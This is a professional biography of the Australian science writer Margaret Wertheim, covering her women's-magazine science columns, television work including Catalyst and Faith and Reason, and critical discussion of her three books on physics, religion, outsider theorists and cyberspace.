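# Margaret Wertheim: a professional biography

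## From physics student to science journalist and broadcaster

Margaret Wertheim (born 1958) is an Australian science writer, curator and artist who trained in physics and mathematics and has lived in the United States since 1991. She spent her first decade as a journalist explaining science in women's magazines and on television. She then wrote three books on the culture of physics: *Pythagoras' Trousers* (1995), on physics, religion and women; *The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace* (1999), a history of ideas about space from Dante to the internet; and *Physics on the Fringe* (2011), on people who build theories of the universe with little or no scientific training. In 2003 she and her twin sister Christine, who comes from the art world, founded the Institute For Figuring in Los Angeles to present the aesthetic side of science and mathematics. Its best-known project is the Crochet Coral Reef,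 which thousands of volunteers have helped make. Much of Wertheim's work starts from the practical problem, which she met early, that most people never open a science magazine.

### Training

Wertheim went to a small school on the outskirts of Brisbane that was trying out a new mathematics programme. In a 2015 interview with Tega Brain for the magazine Guernica, she recalled a grade-six lesson on circles. Her teacher, Mr Marshall, guided the pupils to work out for themselves the value of pi, the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. The lesson left Wertheim wondering what it could mean that pi was somehow in the sun and the moon, since they are circles too.

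She told the story again to the broadcaster Krista Tippett in On Being's *The Grandeur and Limits of Science* (2017). This time she said she was "maybe 6 or 7", lying on the grass after a lesson on pi, whereas a grade-six pupil would have been ten or eleven. The puzzle is the same in both versions, and she told Tippett it is the great philosophical question she wants to understand in her life.

Wertheim first took a Bachelor of Science in pure and applied physics at the University of Queensland. She was not yet ready to leave science, so she took a second degree, a Bachelor of Arts in pure mathematics and computing, at the University of Sydney. Computer science was then a new field, and she and her contemporaries assumed that women and men would soon practise it in equal numbers. Thirty years later she pointed out to Brain that the percentage of women taking computer science degrees had fallen.

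She had expected to become a research physicist. She told Brain that she changed course because, after six years, university science felt too isolated from other human activity. In Deakin University's *Art, play and science*, a profile from about 2017, she explained the change more warmly, saying that science and mathematics offer a beautiful way of seeing the world and that she wanted other people to have access to it.

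### Science in women's magazines

Wertheim began writing in 1982, when she knew of only two other science writers in Australia. She especially wanted to reach women, so she turned to women's magazines, which women read in vast numbers. She persuaded a new Australian magazine, *Follow Me*, to give her a regular column on science and technology, and later did the same at *Vogue Australia* and *Elle Australia*. She wrote such columns for ten years, which to her knowledge nobody else in the world has done.

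Wertheim's columns covered subjects from cosmology to biotechnology and computing. One was about dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. Wertheim approached it through the motions of galaxies, some of which the expansion of the universe after the Big Bang does not explain. Another was about how to warn people away from a nuclear waste burial site 100,000 years from now. No language lasts that long, so an ordinary written sign would not work. Wertheim treated the problem as both ethical and technical.

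Wertheim told Brain that writing about cosmology for *Vogue* was much harder than writing about it for *The New York Times*, which she has also done. Her column had to compete for attention with a facing page that might carry an eyeliner advertisement or an article on skirt lengths, and she could not assume that readers knew any of the jargon. She did assume that they were intelligent and deeply interested in the world. She looked for playful angles, such as contrasting dark matter with the dark eye shadow that readers might care more about, and for parallels between scientific ideas and readers' own experiences. Sometimes she appealed to beauty, since *Vogue* is about beauty and she finds many scientific ideas beautiful. She tried to include women scientists but did not make it a rule.

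It is hard to know how well this worked, because the account is Wertheim's own, from more than twenty years later, and includes no figures on who read the columns. Other writers do not seem to have taken up the model, since in 2015 she knew of no science writing in women's magazines apart from medical stories.

### American newspapers and magazines

After moving to the United States in 1991, Wertheim wrote more for general newspapers and magazines, though she continued to write for Australian outlets. Around 2000, Edge, a website where scientists and writers publish essays and conversations, listed her as a monthly columnist on science and society for *The Age* in Melbourne and as senior science reviewer for *The Australian's Review of Books*.

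In Los Angeles she wrote a column called Quark Soup for the *LA Weekly*, sister paper to New York's *Village Voice*. *Quark Soup* (2004) covers technical origami and the people who design it. She also wrote longer features for the paper. The openings that survive on LA Weekly's *Margaret Wertheim* page are a little like the old magazine columns, introducing a person doing something odd before any theory. A piece on snow crystals begins with the researcher Ken Libbrecht turning a dial up to 2,000 volts while a needle of ice shoots out from a probe. Another begins with the neuroscientist Christof Koch hanging a hundred feet above her.

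Wertheim later told Tippett that by the middle of the decade she was having trouble persuading science editors to take pieces on subjects that fascinated her. The art and culture magazine *Cabinet* did take them, and she became a contributing editor there. Cabinet's *Margaret Wertheim* page starts in the winter of 2004–05 with an interview about crocheting the hyperbolic plane, the surface on which the Crochet Coral Reef is based. Later pieces cover paper folding, knot theory and the branching patterns left by electrical discharges. More recently, she has written for publications including *The Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the online essay magazine *Aeon*.

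### Television and interactive video

By 1998 Wertheim had written ten television documentaries and had written and directed three interactive video programmes, according to PBS's biography *About Margaret Wertheim*. One of the interactive programmes was *What About AIDS* (1988), a Canadian public health project on laser disc, a medium then new to most viewers. A single 12-inch disc held 50,000 photographs or two hours of video, and a computer could call up any frame on it (Los Angeles Times, 1989). Viewers could therefore press buttons to choose what to see instead of watching straight through, as they would with a videotape.

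*Catalyst*, the series for which Wertheim is best known in Australian television, followed in 1990. It had six episodes of about 28 minutes each. The State Library of New South Wales catalogue credits Wertheim as deviser and writer, and Wertheim and Colin Haynes as directors. Tru-Vu Pictures and the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) produced the series. Screen Australia, the federal film agency, describes it as mixing science with comic sketches and rock videos. The topics included genetics, energy, communications and the physics of motion. Kaarin Fairfax, a rock singer and actor, presented the series, and the comedians Peter Rowsthorn and Mandy Salomon also appeared. Schools could buy it on six videocassettes with an 84-page book of notes and activities written by a network of science teachers in Victoria.

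The library's summary describes the series as for students in the early years of secondary school, and Screen Australia's describes it as for teenagers. Wertheim has since said it was aimed at teenage girls. These descriptions can all be true if she had girls most in mind but the ABC offered the series to everyone of that age.

Wikipedia's *Catalyst (1990 TV program)* collects three favourable newspaper reviews of the series. The warmest was by the education commentator Peter Pockley in the *Sydney Morning Herald*, who thought it the best television for that age group he had seen anywhere. The reviews don't show what pupils learned from it. PBS calls the series award-winning without naming an award, and Screen Australia lists the Cairo International Film Festival of 1991. The ABC science magazine programme of the same name, which began in 2001, is a different production.

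Wertheim wrote and hosted *Faith and Reason*, a one-hour documentary that most PBS stations showed on 11 September 1998, and wrote the accompanying guide for teachers. The documentary brought her work to religious believers, another audience that science writers seldom address. In *Untangling the Religion-Science Debate* (Mason, 1998), she told the television critic of *The Christian Science Monitor* that she wanted to show that science and religion had not been enemies through their long history, and that a first-rate scientist could still be a person of faith. She thought that if people had to choose between science and spirituality, science would lose in the long run.

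In PBS's *Full Program Transcript*, the historical argument relies on the historian Ronald Numbers. The medieval and Renaissance Church supported astronomy, partly because it needed an accurate date for Easter. Copernicus, Kepler and Newton were all deeply religious. The Church burned Giordano Bruno in 1600 for religious heresies, such as denying the divinity of Jesus, not for his ideas about other worlds. On this account, the idea of a long war between science and religion dates from the late nineteenth century, after Darwin, when John William Draper and Andrew Dixon White wrote best-selling books about it.

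The rest of the hour is mostly interviews, organised around evolution, genetics, cosmology and technology. George Coyne, a Jesuit who directed the Vatican Observatory, says his research enriches his prayer. Francis Collins, then coordinating the Human Genome Project, sees Christ's healings as a mandate for medical genetics. Richard Dawkins and the physicist Steven Weinberg dissent. Dawkins cannot see what theology has added to human understanding. Weinberg objects to colleagues who use the word "God" for the laws of nature, since historically the word has meant "an interested personality". Coyne partly concedes this, accepting that the God of the cosmologists and the God of faith are totally different realities.

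Mason praised the programme's "quiet authority" and found the filmmaking spare, probably for lack of money. A sharper criticism would be that Dawkins and Weinberg are heavily outnumbered, and that Wertheim gives the last word to Robert Russell, a physicist and minister whose centre co-sponsored the Vatican conferences that the film covers. The programme is also generous to the Church in its treatment of Galileo. Wertheim calls the Church's conduct "far from admirable" and mentions his eight years of house arrest, but she suggests that Galileo could probably have avoided the whole conflict had he been less arrogant. PBS's *About the Educator's Guide* lists among the funders the John Templeton Foundation, which exists in part to bring science and religion together. Wertheim also received a Templeton book award for *Pythagoras' Trousers*. None of this undermines the case against the story of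 warfare between science and religion, but a viewer would have come away with little sense of how many scientists shared Dawkins's impatience.

### Who reads science magazines

Wertheim had long suspected that ordinary science journalism failed to reach most of its potential audience. People at parties kept telling her that they had bought Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* but couldn't get past the first chapter. They asked her for a physics book they could understand, and she had none to recommend. In 2002, she told Brain, she did "the formal research" and gathered statistics on who reads science magazines. The typical reader was a white man over forty with a high income.

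In the abstract of *Filling the Void*, a talk she gave to American physicists in 2005, Wertheim cites a survey of subscribers to science magazines in which roughly 80% were white, male, well educated and over forty. She does not name the magazines, give the sample size or say who carried out the survey. Her phrase about gathering statistics suggests that she may have compiled figures from the magazines themselves, but that is a guess.

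The wording doesn't make clear whether 80% of subscribers had all four traits at once, which would make the audience extraordinarily narrow, or 80% had each trait separately. In the second case, if the traits were unrelated, only about 41% would have had all four (0.8⁴). There is also no comparison with the general population. If the magazines were American, the racial figure is less telling than the one for sex, because most American adults at the time were white. The finding is plausible and fits what Wertheim had seen in twenty years of work, but it is too thinly documented to be a reliable measurement. It convinced her that new readers would need a new kind of forum, and she founded the Institute For Figuring the next year.

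### Fellowships, awards and work in 2026

Wertheim has worked mainly outside universities but has been affiliated with several institutions. By about 2000 she held a fellowship at the Los Angeles Institute for the Humanities and was a research associate of the American Museum of Natural History in New York. She was Discovery Fellow at the University of Southern California in 2012–13 and Vice-Chancellor's Fellow at the University of Melbourne in 2015. Her awards include the American Institute of Biological Sciences' prize for print journalism (2006), the Autry Museum's Theo Westenberger Award (2011) and Australia's Scientia Medal (2017). The American Association of Physics Teachers also gave her its 2016 Klopsteg Memorial Lecture Award, which goes to educators who have made notable and creative contributions to the teaching of physics (AAPT, *Margaret Wertheim Named as Recipient of the 2016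 Klopsteg Memorial Lecture Award*, 2016).

Around 2017 she began a PhD at Deakin University in Melbourne on the theoretical implications of the Crochet Coral Reef, supervised by Jondi Keane, who works on artistic practice, and Russell Tytler, who works on education. She does not appear to have completed it. The podcast host Damiani's (2024) introduction of her in *Margaret Wertheim* and a recent biography from the science conference Falling Walls both mention degrees in mathematics and physics but no doctorate, although short biographies can leave things out.

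Her newsletter, *Science Goddess*, began as a blog in 2017 and moved to Substack in 2023. In her first post there, she asked who science writing is for. Wertheim (2023), in *SCIENCE GODDESS*, described her approach as sharing the "conceptual enchantments" of science while criticising its social, political and cultural side. In June 2026 the newsletter directory Reletter's *SCIENCE GODDESS* page still listed it as active and weekly, but it had published only 29 issues in three years, the latest five months earlier. Recent subjects included whether a sea slug understands hyperbolic mathematics and how Wertheim avoided a dinner with Jeffrey Epstein.

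On the same page, she describes her current work as "Writing new book on Dimension." She presumably means dimension in the geometric sense, the number of independent directions in a space, which would fit with her earlier book on the history of space. She gives no title, publisher or date there.

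## Two books on who may do physics: Pythagoras' Trousers and Physics on the Fringe

Wertheim began her first book, *Pythagoras' Trousers* (1995), in response to people at parties who wanted a physics book they could understand. She told On Being that she had not intended to write about religion, but found that physicists had been occupied with God from the start. The book became a history of physics as a religious activity and an explanation of why so few women do physics. *Physics on the Fringe* (2011) is about people who are outside physics because they lack the training, though each believes he has found the true theory of the universe.

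### Physics as a priesthood

*Pythagoras' Trousers* starts with Pythagoras of Samos, who lived from about 570 to 500 BC. Pythagoras believed that numbers were literally gods, and that anyone who found a mathematical relationship in nature had found the true reality behind material things. He considered this knowledge sacred, so he kept it for people who had purified mind and body, and his followers studied mathematics as a religious community. He wore Persian trousers instead of Greek robes. Christianity Today's *Gender Warp* (1996) explains that the trousers stand for the Eastern, religious side of his teaching and, for a modern reader, also for male dominance.

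Aristotle, who explained nature more by qualities than by numbers, had much more influence in the ancient and medieval world. In *Pythagoras' Trousers*, according to Scaruffi (2015), Wertheim interprets his success as a conscious Greek decision to reject mathematical science. The Pythagorean idea survived in Neoplatonism, a late ancient philosophy that influenced Christian theology, and returned in Christian form in the Renaissance. Nicholas of Cusa, a fifteenth-century cardinal, taught that mathematics was the image of God's mind. On Wertheim's account, new observations had little influence on Copernicus, who put the sun at the centre because he thought a mathematically minded Creator could not have made anything as asymmetrical as Ptolemy's earth-centred system. Kepler believed that God had implanted geometry in human beings along with his own likeness. For Newton, absolute space was God's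 "sensorium", roughly the organ by which God perceives the world.

Mathematical science therefore developed inside Christian institutions that shut women out. Universities did not admit them, and dons, like priests, had to be celibate. Wertheim adds that physicists came to see themselves as a kind of priesthood, whose task was to read the book of Nature as the clergy read the Bible. Many early modern scientists preached chastity as a condition of good work, and some avoided women's company altogether. Francis Bacon imagined a future scientific society in which women stayed hidden behind screens. The Royal Society, founded in London in 1660, barred women, and its admirers hailed it as the beginning of Bacon's dream.

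Physics later lost much of its religious tone, and Wertheim thinks Einstein brought it back. She sees it in book titles such as Paul Davies's *The Mind of God*, and in the search for a theory of everything, a single theory covering all four basic physical forces. She compares the conviction that one force must lie behind everything to monotheism. "Now God has become the PR mascot for physics," she told Picardie in *Pythagoras debagged* when the British edition came out.

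Two of the women in the book met this exclusion three centuries apart. NZSM Online's *Under The Microscope* recounts that Maria Cunitz set out to simplify Kepler's difficult planetary tables, and that many people refused to believe the work was her own. Lise Meitner, an Austrian-born Jewish physicist, worked for years with the chemist Otto Hahn. When the physicist Ernest Rutherford visited the Berlin laboratory, he expected Meitner to take his wife shopping while the men talked physics. After Meitner fled Germany for Sweden, Hahn wrote to her that uranium hit by neutrons somehow turned into much smaller atoms of barium. On a country walk with her nephew, Otto Frisch, she realised that the uranium atom had split in two. Hahn alone received the 1944 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Wertheim speculates that Meitner would have received it had she been a man, though her exile may also have counted against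 her.

### Why physics more than other subjects

Both of these stories can be explained without religion. Women also had to fight their way into medicine, law and every university subject, so Wertheim has to say what is special about physics. In a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Who Wears the Pants?* (1995), she calls physics the "most orthodox denomination" of the scientific church and predicts that it will be the last to let women in. Physicists ask about the origin and ultimate nature of things, and theologians regarded those questions as theirs.

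Nobody seriously disputes Wertheim's claim that physics developed in Christian institutions that banned women, but so did most other learning in Europe. Only her other claim, that physicists see themselves as a kind of priesthood, could explain why physics lagged behind other fields in including women, and the evidence for it is thin. The best objection, from Kirkus Reviews' 1995 review of *Pythagoras' Trousers*, is that engineering and computer science also have few women, although theology has hardly anything to do with them. Wertheim's own experience supports this, since she saw the proportion of women in computing fall after she had studied it. The review adds that many physicists consider theories of everything an illusory game or a bore.

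Mathematics and biology also pose problems for her argument. If the sacredness of numbers kept women out, mathematics should be the hardest subject for them to enter, yet Christianity Today lists it with biology and chemistry as a field where women were increasingly well represented. Biologists since Darwin have intruded on theology at least as much as physicists have, but the book does not discuss biology. The original Pythagoreans also seem to have included women, but by the time of Aristotle, the great opponent of mathematical science, philosophers were declaring women inferior.

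The Christian Science Monitor reports that in 1990 women made up 41 per cent of biologists but only 3 per cent of full professors of physics. The gap was large, but the comparison exaggerates it, because full professors are the most senior group and would have entered the field decades earlier.

A weaker version of the thesis survives these objections. Religious ideas may have given physicists a grand picture of their work that may have made the subject unattractive to women who could by then have entered it. Wertheim writes in the book that the "almost antihuman focus" of physics alienates many women and many men, and she gives her own departure after six years at university as an example. This weaker version is plausible, but it is a claim about the culture of physics in the 1970s and 1980s, which 2,500 years of history can't establish.

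Her remedy is to let women help decide what physics is for. She denies that the sexes differ innately in this respect, but says women would bring other perspectives and set more useful goals because they have grown up differently. The Christian Science Monitor suggests that an establishment physicist might call this argument circular and ask whether women would still think differently if they had the same training and opportunities as men.

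Wertheim's complaint is partly about money. She writes that physicists who ask for billions of dollars to pursue a theory of everything have become "like a decadent priesthood". She told Picardie that since they admit the theory will have no practical use and defend it as beautiful, it should compete with the arts budget. She still hopes to see relativity and quantum mechanics unified in her lifetime. But physicists also use particle accelerators to test much more modest theories, so only part of the machines' cost can be attributed to the pursuit of a theory of everything.

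Reviewers generally liked the history better than the thesis. Waugh (1997), in *Skirting the main issues*, found the case for women physicists "excellent, if not watertight" and read the book as eagerly as a novel. In *The Independent* the same year, Jenny Turner thought the introduction stated the argument elegantly but was disappointed by the rest. She thought Wertheim lost sight of the book's most interesting promise, which was to show how "fantasies of universal mastery" had motivated physicists. Religious reviewers responded warmly. First Things' *Pythagoras’ Trousers* (1996) called the book "no feminist screed". Christianity Today recommended it as a corrective to the story of warfare between science and faith, but disagreed with Wertheim's wish to rid physics of its religious undercurrents.

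### The objection to Platonism

Wertheim does not object to mathematics itself. She writes that "Mathematical Man", her name for the typical physicist, "does not need a sex change, just a major personality realignment". She rejects Platonism, the view that mathematical forms are the true reality behind material things, and would rather call it Pythagoreanism, after its real founder.

Wertheim does not share the Platonist belief that numbers and equations exist beyond the world. Speaking to On Being, she used the number four to explain the belief's appeal. Four mountains will eventually crumble and four apples will rot, but the number seems to last for ever, so a Platonist takes it to be more real than the apples. Wertheim argues that people are embodied beings first, and that pain and happiness are real whether or not an equation can describe them. She thinks similarly about general relativity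 and quantum mechanics, which do not fit together mathematically. In her view the universe "is just getting on with it" and the mismatch is a problem only for human beings, though physicists often write about it as a problem for reality.

The reality of pain is a good objection to the view that only equations exist. It is a weaker objection to a modest Platonist, who can believe that numbers exist independently of us and that pains and apples exist too. Wertheim also has no explanation for why mathematics describes the world so well, the puzzle about pi that she has had since childhood. She understands the appeal of the view she rejects. She told Picardie that, growing up in a chaotic home, she was drawn to the calm of mathematics, "the very thing that I end up critiquing in my book".

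### Jim Carter and the circlon

For about fifteen years before *Physics on the Fringe* appeared, Wertheim collected letters, brochures, books and poems from people with their own theories of the universe. Harris (2012) reports in *Crackpots and consequences* that the collection came to fill two long shelves. According to Bookforum, one correspondent was working on a theory of a universe shaped like a raspberry with twelve lobes. Many of the theorists have a technical background, often in engineering, but they distrust mathematics and explain their ideas in words. Almost all are men working alone, whereas the makers of the crochet reef, which Wertheim was developing at the same time, are nearly all women working together.

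Her main subject is Jim Carter, who runs a trailer park in Washington State and has spent more than fifty years on his theory. In the 1970s he dived for abalone, an edible sea snail, off Catalina Island. A good day's diving earned him enough to spend a week at home working on his physics. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in 2012, calls him a capable engineer. Carter invented a bag that uses compressed air to raise heavy loads from the seabed, and it soon earned him more than the abalone had.

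His theory also came from diving. The air he breathed out through his equipment sometimes rose as a perfect ring of bubbles, and he came to believe that everything in the universe consists of rings, which he called circlons. *Fields Apart*, in The American Scholar, compares a circlon to a long spring coiled into a doughnut. Circlons are mechanical objects, and Carter rejects the fields, such as the magnetic field, that physicists use to explain how things act on each other at a distance. He describes the history of the universe as successive generations of circlons, which reproduce and split. He sets out to explain matter, the periodic table, gravity and the creation of the universe with them.

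In Carter's account of gravity, when an object seems to drop, the earth is in fact rising to meet it (Moore, 2016, *The Wild Borderlands of Science and Technology*). Objects fall all over the globe, so the earth would have to be expanding in every direction. People and their measuring sticks would have to expand with it, or the change would be noticeable. Even then, it is hard to see what would keep the moon in its orbit.

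Unlike most outsider physicists, Carter does experiments. He used garbage cans, rubber sheeting and a fog machine to make large, long-lived smoke rings in his backyard. The rings could interact and stay stable, and Carter concluded that circlons can do the same. He considers this as good a test as physicists get from particle accelerators, at a millionth of the cost. But smoke rings would behave this way whether or not atoms were made of rings, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer Carter's theory to any other. Harris notes that one of his theories makes a prediction that could fail, though checking it would take a space mission.

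### The vortex atom

Carter learned from Wertheim that two eminent Victorians had done much the same thing 130 years earlier. Hermann von Helmholtz had shown mathematically that a vortex ring in a frictionless fluid would last for ever. The Scottish mathematician P. G. Tait tested this with smoke. According to the American Physical Society, he cut a circular hole in the front of a cardboard box, covered the back with a rubber diaphragm and filled the box with thick chemical smoke. When he punched the diaphragm, a perfect smoke ring shot out and crossed the room without breaking up. It could bounce off another ring as if both were rubber.

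Tait showed the rings to his friend William Thomson, the physicist later known as Lord Kelvin. Thomson proposed that every atom is a vortex in the ether, a fluid that physicists then believed filled all space, and that each chemical element corresponds to a different kind of knot in the vortex. PBS's *Beautiful Losers* points out that the theory offered naturally stable building blocks with enough variety for chemistry. It also needed fewer assumptions. In *On Vortex Atoms*, Thomson (1867) complained that a hard, indivisible atom explains a property of matter only if one first attributes that property to the atom. To explain why gases are elastic, for instance, his opponents had to assume something about how atoms collide, whereas Tait's rings bounced without any extra assumption.

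Thomson had given up the theory by 1890, and it lasted no more than thirty years, according to nLab's *On Vortex Atoms*. He and Tait never found convincing evidence that real atoms had anything to do with vortices, and later discoveries weakened the idea further. The electron, discovered in 1897, was a part of the atom that nobody had predicted from knots, and after Einstein's special relativity of 1905 physicists no longer needed an ether. But Tait's work on classifying knots helped to found the mathematical theory of knots.

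Wertheim asks why Carter should be treated differently from Thomson and Tait. Her question is fair as far as courtesy goes, since their rank won them a long and respectful hearing that Carter never had. But physicists abandoned the vortex atom despite Thomson's reputation.

### Feeling at home in the universe

Wertheim's larger question is who gets to feel "at home in the universe" that physicists describe, a phrase she borrows from the complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman. She told Guernica that science has a practical function, which is to give people things such as microchips and GPS satellites, and a cosmological function, which is to give them a picture of the world they live in. She thinks science is failing a vast number of people in its cosmological function. By her estimate, relativity, quantum theory and string theory are inaccessible to 99 per cent of the population.

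The outsider physicists have felt this failure and refuse to accept it. They have read Stephen Hawking and Brian Greene but could not follow them. They insist that a thoughtful person without a doctorate in mathematics must be able to understand nature. Wertheim says this may or may not be true. She grants that a theory can be hard to understand without being wrong, citing general relativity, which engineers must account for to make GPS accurate. She overstates the theory's accuracy when she says it is correct to something like twenty decimal places, since even the best-tested predictions in physics agree with measurement to only about a dozen digits.

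Once Wertheim has granted this, the outsiders still have a grievance but no argument against physics, because nature may simply be difficult. Their own theories do no better than physics at making a society feel at home in the world, since a theory can hardly do that if only one person believes it. Moore observes that Carter has no following even among other outsiders.

People also probably don't need to read the mathematics to feel at home. Very few could ever read Newton's *Principia*, yet most educated Europeans came to share Newton's picture of the universe. They learned it from translators and popularisers such as Émilie du Châtelet, who translated the *Principia* into French and whom Wertheim discusses in *Pythagoras' Trousers*. Wertheim's columns for *Vogue* also depended on the hope that readers could feel at home without the mathematics. The cosmological problem is real, but it may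 have more to do with how people explain physics than with physics itself.

### String theorists and outsiders

In her most provocative argument, Wertheim compares two conferences. In 2003 she went to a meeting on string cosmology in Santa Barbara. String theorists suppose that the basic constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings in a space with extra dimensions. The participants were excited that there might be 10⁵⁰⁰ versions of the theory, though there was no evidence for any of them. She found it by far the most surreal physics event she had attended, and according to Woit, it prompted her to write *Physics on the Fringe*. In 2010 she went to the annual conference of the Natural Philosophy Alliance, an association of outsiders, where 121 people presented 121 theories of the universe. She asks why anyone should pay more attention to the first group than to the second.

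Wertheim rejects the obvious answer that training determines who may do physics. She asks whether theoretical physics is more like brain surgery, which only qualified people should do, or like making art or making love, which anyone may do. Peter Woit, a mathematician and critic of string theory, agrees that credentials can't settle the question. He points to Stephen Wolfram, who has a doctorate in particle theory and later claimed that simple computer-like rules could replace conventional fundamental physics.

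Dyson gives a better answer, which is experiment. Experiments test theories rigorously in most of physics, and only trained people can do them with the necessary care, so there is good reason to listen to the experts. He makes an exception for string cosmology, which has become detached from experiment, and says the title *Physics on the Fringe* fits it too. Harris similarly objects that most theoretical physics, unlike string theory, has "truckloads" of evidence behind it, and she wishes Wertheim had said more about this.

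Even the exception may concede too much, because string theorists try to preserve the tested results of relativity and quantum mechanics, while Carter throws out the theories that produced them. String theory and Carter's theory may both lack supporting evidence, but only Carter's contradicts a great deal of existing evidence. Wertheim has replied that she was not trying to judge whether any theory was right. In a comment on Woit's blog post *Dyson on Fringe Physics, String Cosmology and Hermann Weyl*, she wrote that she wanted to ask how society decides which theories and experts to listen to. That is a fair question, but experimental success has to be a large part of the answer.

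Harris also complains that most outsiders are unlike Carter, who is sane, likeable and unusually coherent. Many of their letters are angry, and she knows of one person who was seriously harmed by a crank with money and power. The *Journal of Scientific Exploration*, which is more open to unorthodox science than most journals, criticized the book from the opposite side. Its exasperated review called circlons "way-way-out pseudo-science" and not a fair example of fringe physics.

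The historian Michael Gordin was more favourable in *American Scientist* in 2012. In a passage quoted on Wertheim's *Physics on the Fringe* web page, he called the book beautifully written and said it showed "just how muddy the waters are" between legitimate and fringe science. In his own book that year, on the bestselling author Immanuel Velikovsky, Gordin also concluded that scientists cannot keep fringe theorists out merely by calling them unscientific. But he gives scientists a stronger reason for trying than Wertheim's story of Carter might suggest. In her review of both books, Moore explains that American scientists in 1950 had seen the Soviet state impose T. D. Lysenko's false theory of genetics and feared that people outside science might again decide what counted as true.

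Velikovsky, who claimed that Venus and Mars had collided with the earth within human memory, was also a friend of Dyson's. In 1977 he asked Dyson to endorse a new book, and Dyson offered a statement that rejected the science but compared Velikovsky to the poet William Blake. Velikovsky, who wanted honour as a scientist, asked how Dyson would like to be called the reincarnation of Jules Verne. The statement never appeared.

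Wertheim's comparison of outsider physicists with outsider artists, the untrained painters and sculptors she named them after, has the same difficulty. A painting can succeed whatever the painter believed, but Carter is making claims about atoms, and admiring them only as works of imagination sets aside what he cares about most. Art galleries have nevertheless shown such work. In 2013 the Hayward Gallery in London held *An Alternative Guide to the Universe*, an exhibition about mavericks, outsiders and visionaries, and Wertheim contributed to the catalogue, which Ralph Rugoff edited.

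## The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace and the technological heaven

Between her two books about physicists, Wertheim published *The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace* (1999), a history of how people in the West have imagined space. Here too she asks how anyone can feel at home in the universe that physicists describe. According to Scaruffi's (2015) notes on the book, her premise is that people's ideas of space largely shape their ideas of the self. Medieval Christians believed in one space for bodies and another for souls, and thought of themselves as having both a body and a soul. People who believe only in physical space tend to think of themselves as just bodies. Wertheim argues that many people find this hard to live with, and that by the 1990s some of them were looking for a place for the soul in computer networks.

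### Dante and Giotto

Wertheim explains the medieval picture through Dante's *Divine Comedy*, which describes a journey through Hell, Purgatory and Heaven. She calls these realms soul-space, because Dante's readers took them to be real but not physical. Their layout had a moral meaning. Pizzichini explains in *Virtually Heaven?* that sin acts like gravity in the poem and pulls souls down towards Hell. Dante sheds sin as he climbs through Purgatory, until he is light enough for Heaven.

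Dante puts Hell inside the earth and Heaven above the stars, which makes soul-space sound physical. MIT Technology Review's *Dogs and Gods Both Welcome* (1999) reports that Wertheim does not think this entirely fanciful, since God and sin gave the medieval universe a real up and down. Theologians had a similar difficulty with the resurrection. They insisted that the blessed would have "glorified" bodies in a place outside space and time, but argued about what that could mean.

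Wertheim argues that painters began to undermine this picture while trying to serve it. Older artists showed spiritual importance by size, but Giotto painted St Francis on the same scale as a beggar. He used both styles in the Arena Chapel in Padua. Broderick (1999), reviewing the book for an Australian newspaper, describes her contrast between the solid, three-dimensional Annunciation and the scene facing the altar, where an outsized Christ sits among angels against a blue spiritual space. The Franciscan Roger Bacon had already urged painters to use geometry. Wertheim explains in a later Brooklyn Rail essay, *Metaverse* (2023), that Bacon hoped to win souls by making viewers feel that Christ and the saints were in front of them. The technique also put holy events into the same measurable space as everything else.

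Wertheim calls the chapel a "hyper-linked virtual reality" and Bacon the first champion of virtual reality. In his 1999 review, *Okay, how is cyberspace like Heaven*, Tofts objects that medieval people read the world through a rigid hierarchy and that Giotto was not the first hypertext author. He is right that the labels add little to the history of perspective, which is interesting without them.

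### No room for the soul

Newton's law of gravity applied to the moon as well as to falling apples, so the heavens became part of the same physical space as the earth. That space also came to have no edge. Wertheim concludes that this left "literally no place" for a soul.

Twentieth-century physicists gave space an even larger role. Einstein showed that it can bend, and Edwin Hubble's discovery that the galaxies are moving apart showed that it has a history. In the 1920s the mathematician Theodor Kaluza added a fifth dimension to Einstein's four, which allowed him to describe gravity and electromagnetism in one theory. String theorists later used as many as eleven dimensions. Wertheim considers this the culmination of space's long rise in importance, because in such theories matter itself is only space curled into patterns. She also tells how Kaluza, who could not swim, studied the theory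 of swimming until he was satisfied, threw himself into the sea and swam. *Soul-searching on the Internet*, a 1999 review in Physics World, describes this anecdote as the one enjoyable moment in the book.

Wertheim's conclusion that an infinite physical universe leaves no place for souls does not follow. Such a universe leaves no room for another physical place outside it, but soul-space was never supposed to be physical. Wertheim relies on the same point when she says that cyberspace exists although no number of physical dimensions could contain it. Her claim is more convincing as a history of how people imagined Heaven, because those who had pictured it above the stars would have found it harder to believe in when astronomers found only more stars there.

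In its review of the book, the science and religion forum Metanexus asks whether scientists invented a new picture of the world or found that the old one was a fantasy. Wertheim describes the change mainly as a loss. She suggests that uniform space has deprived people of purpose, because a universe with no special places offers nowhere to aim for. Metanexus objects that a goal in life is different from a goal on a soccer field.

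### Cyberspace as a place

Wertheim (1999), in *The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace*, dates cyberspace from October 1969, when technicians connected a computer at the University of California, Los Angeles, to another at the Stanford Research Institute. By late 1998 the World Wide Web had more than 300 million pages. She insists that cyberspace is a real space. When she goes online, her body stays in its chair, but some part of her is in a place with its own logic and geography. This place consists of bits, not particles, so neither Newton's laws nor Einstein's describe her movements from one website to another. It could not exist without chips and cables, but she calls it emergent because the physics of the chips does not fully account for it. She concludes that people again live in a "two-phase reality", as they did in the Middle Ages.

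Wertheim's main examples are MUDs, or multi-user domains, which were text-based fantasy worlds. A player created a character by naming and describing it, and could be a vampire, a starship captain or an intelligent mushroom. Players built rooms and made friends, and said they were "gutted" when a character died after hundreds of hours of play. Wertheim calls the *Divine Comedy* "a genuine medieval MUD" because it too has many levels and half-human creatures, and Virgil is the ideal virtual friend. But Pizzichini points out that Dante's ascent is moral, whereas a MUD player who rises to the rank of wizard has gained expertise.

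Physics World complains that Wertheim ignores the many abstract spaces that physicists use, such as Hilbert space, which represents the possible states of a quantum system. But she lists several such spaces to show that the word "space" need not mean physical space. The list weakens her argument that science banished non-physical spaces and cyberspace brought them back, since it suggests that scientists had been using them for generations.

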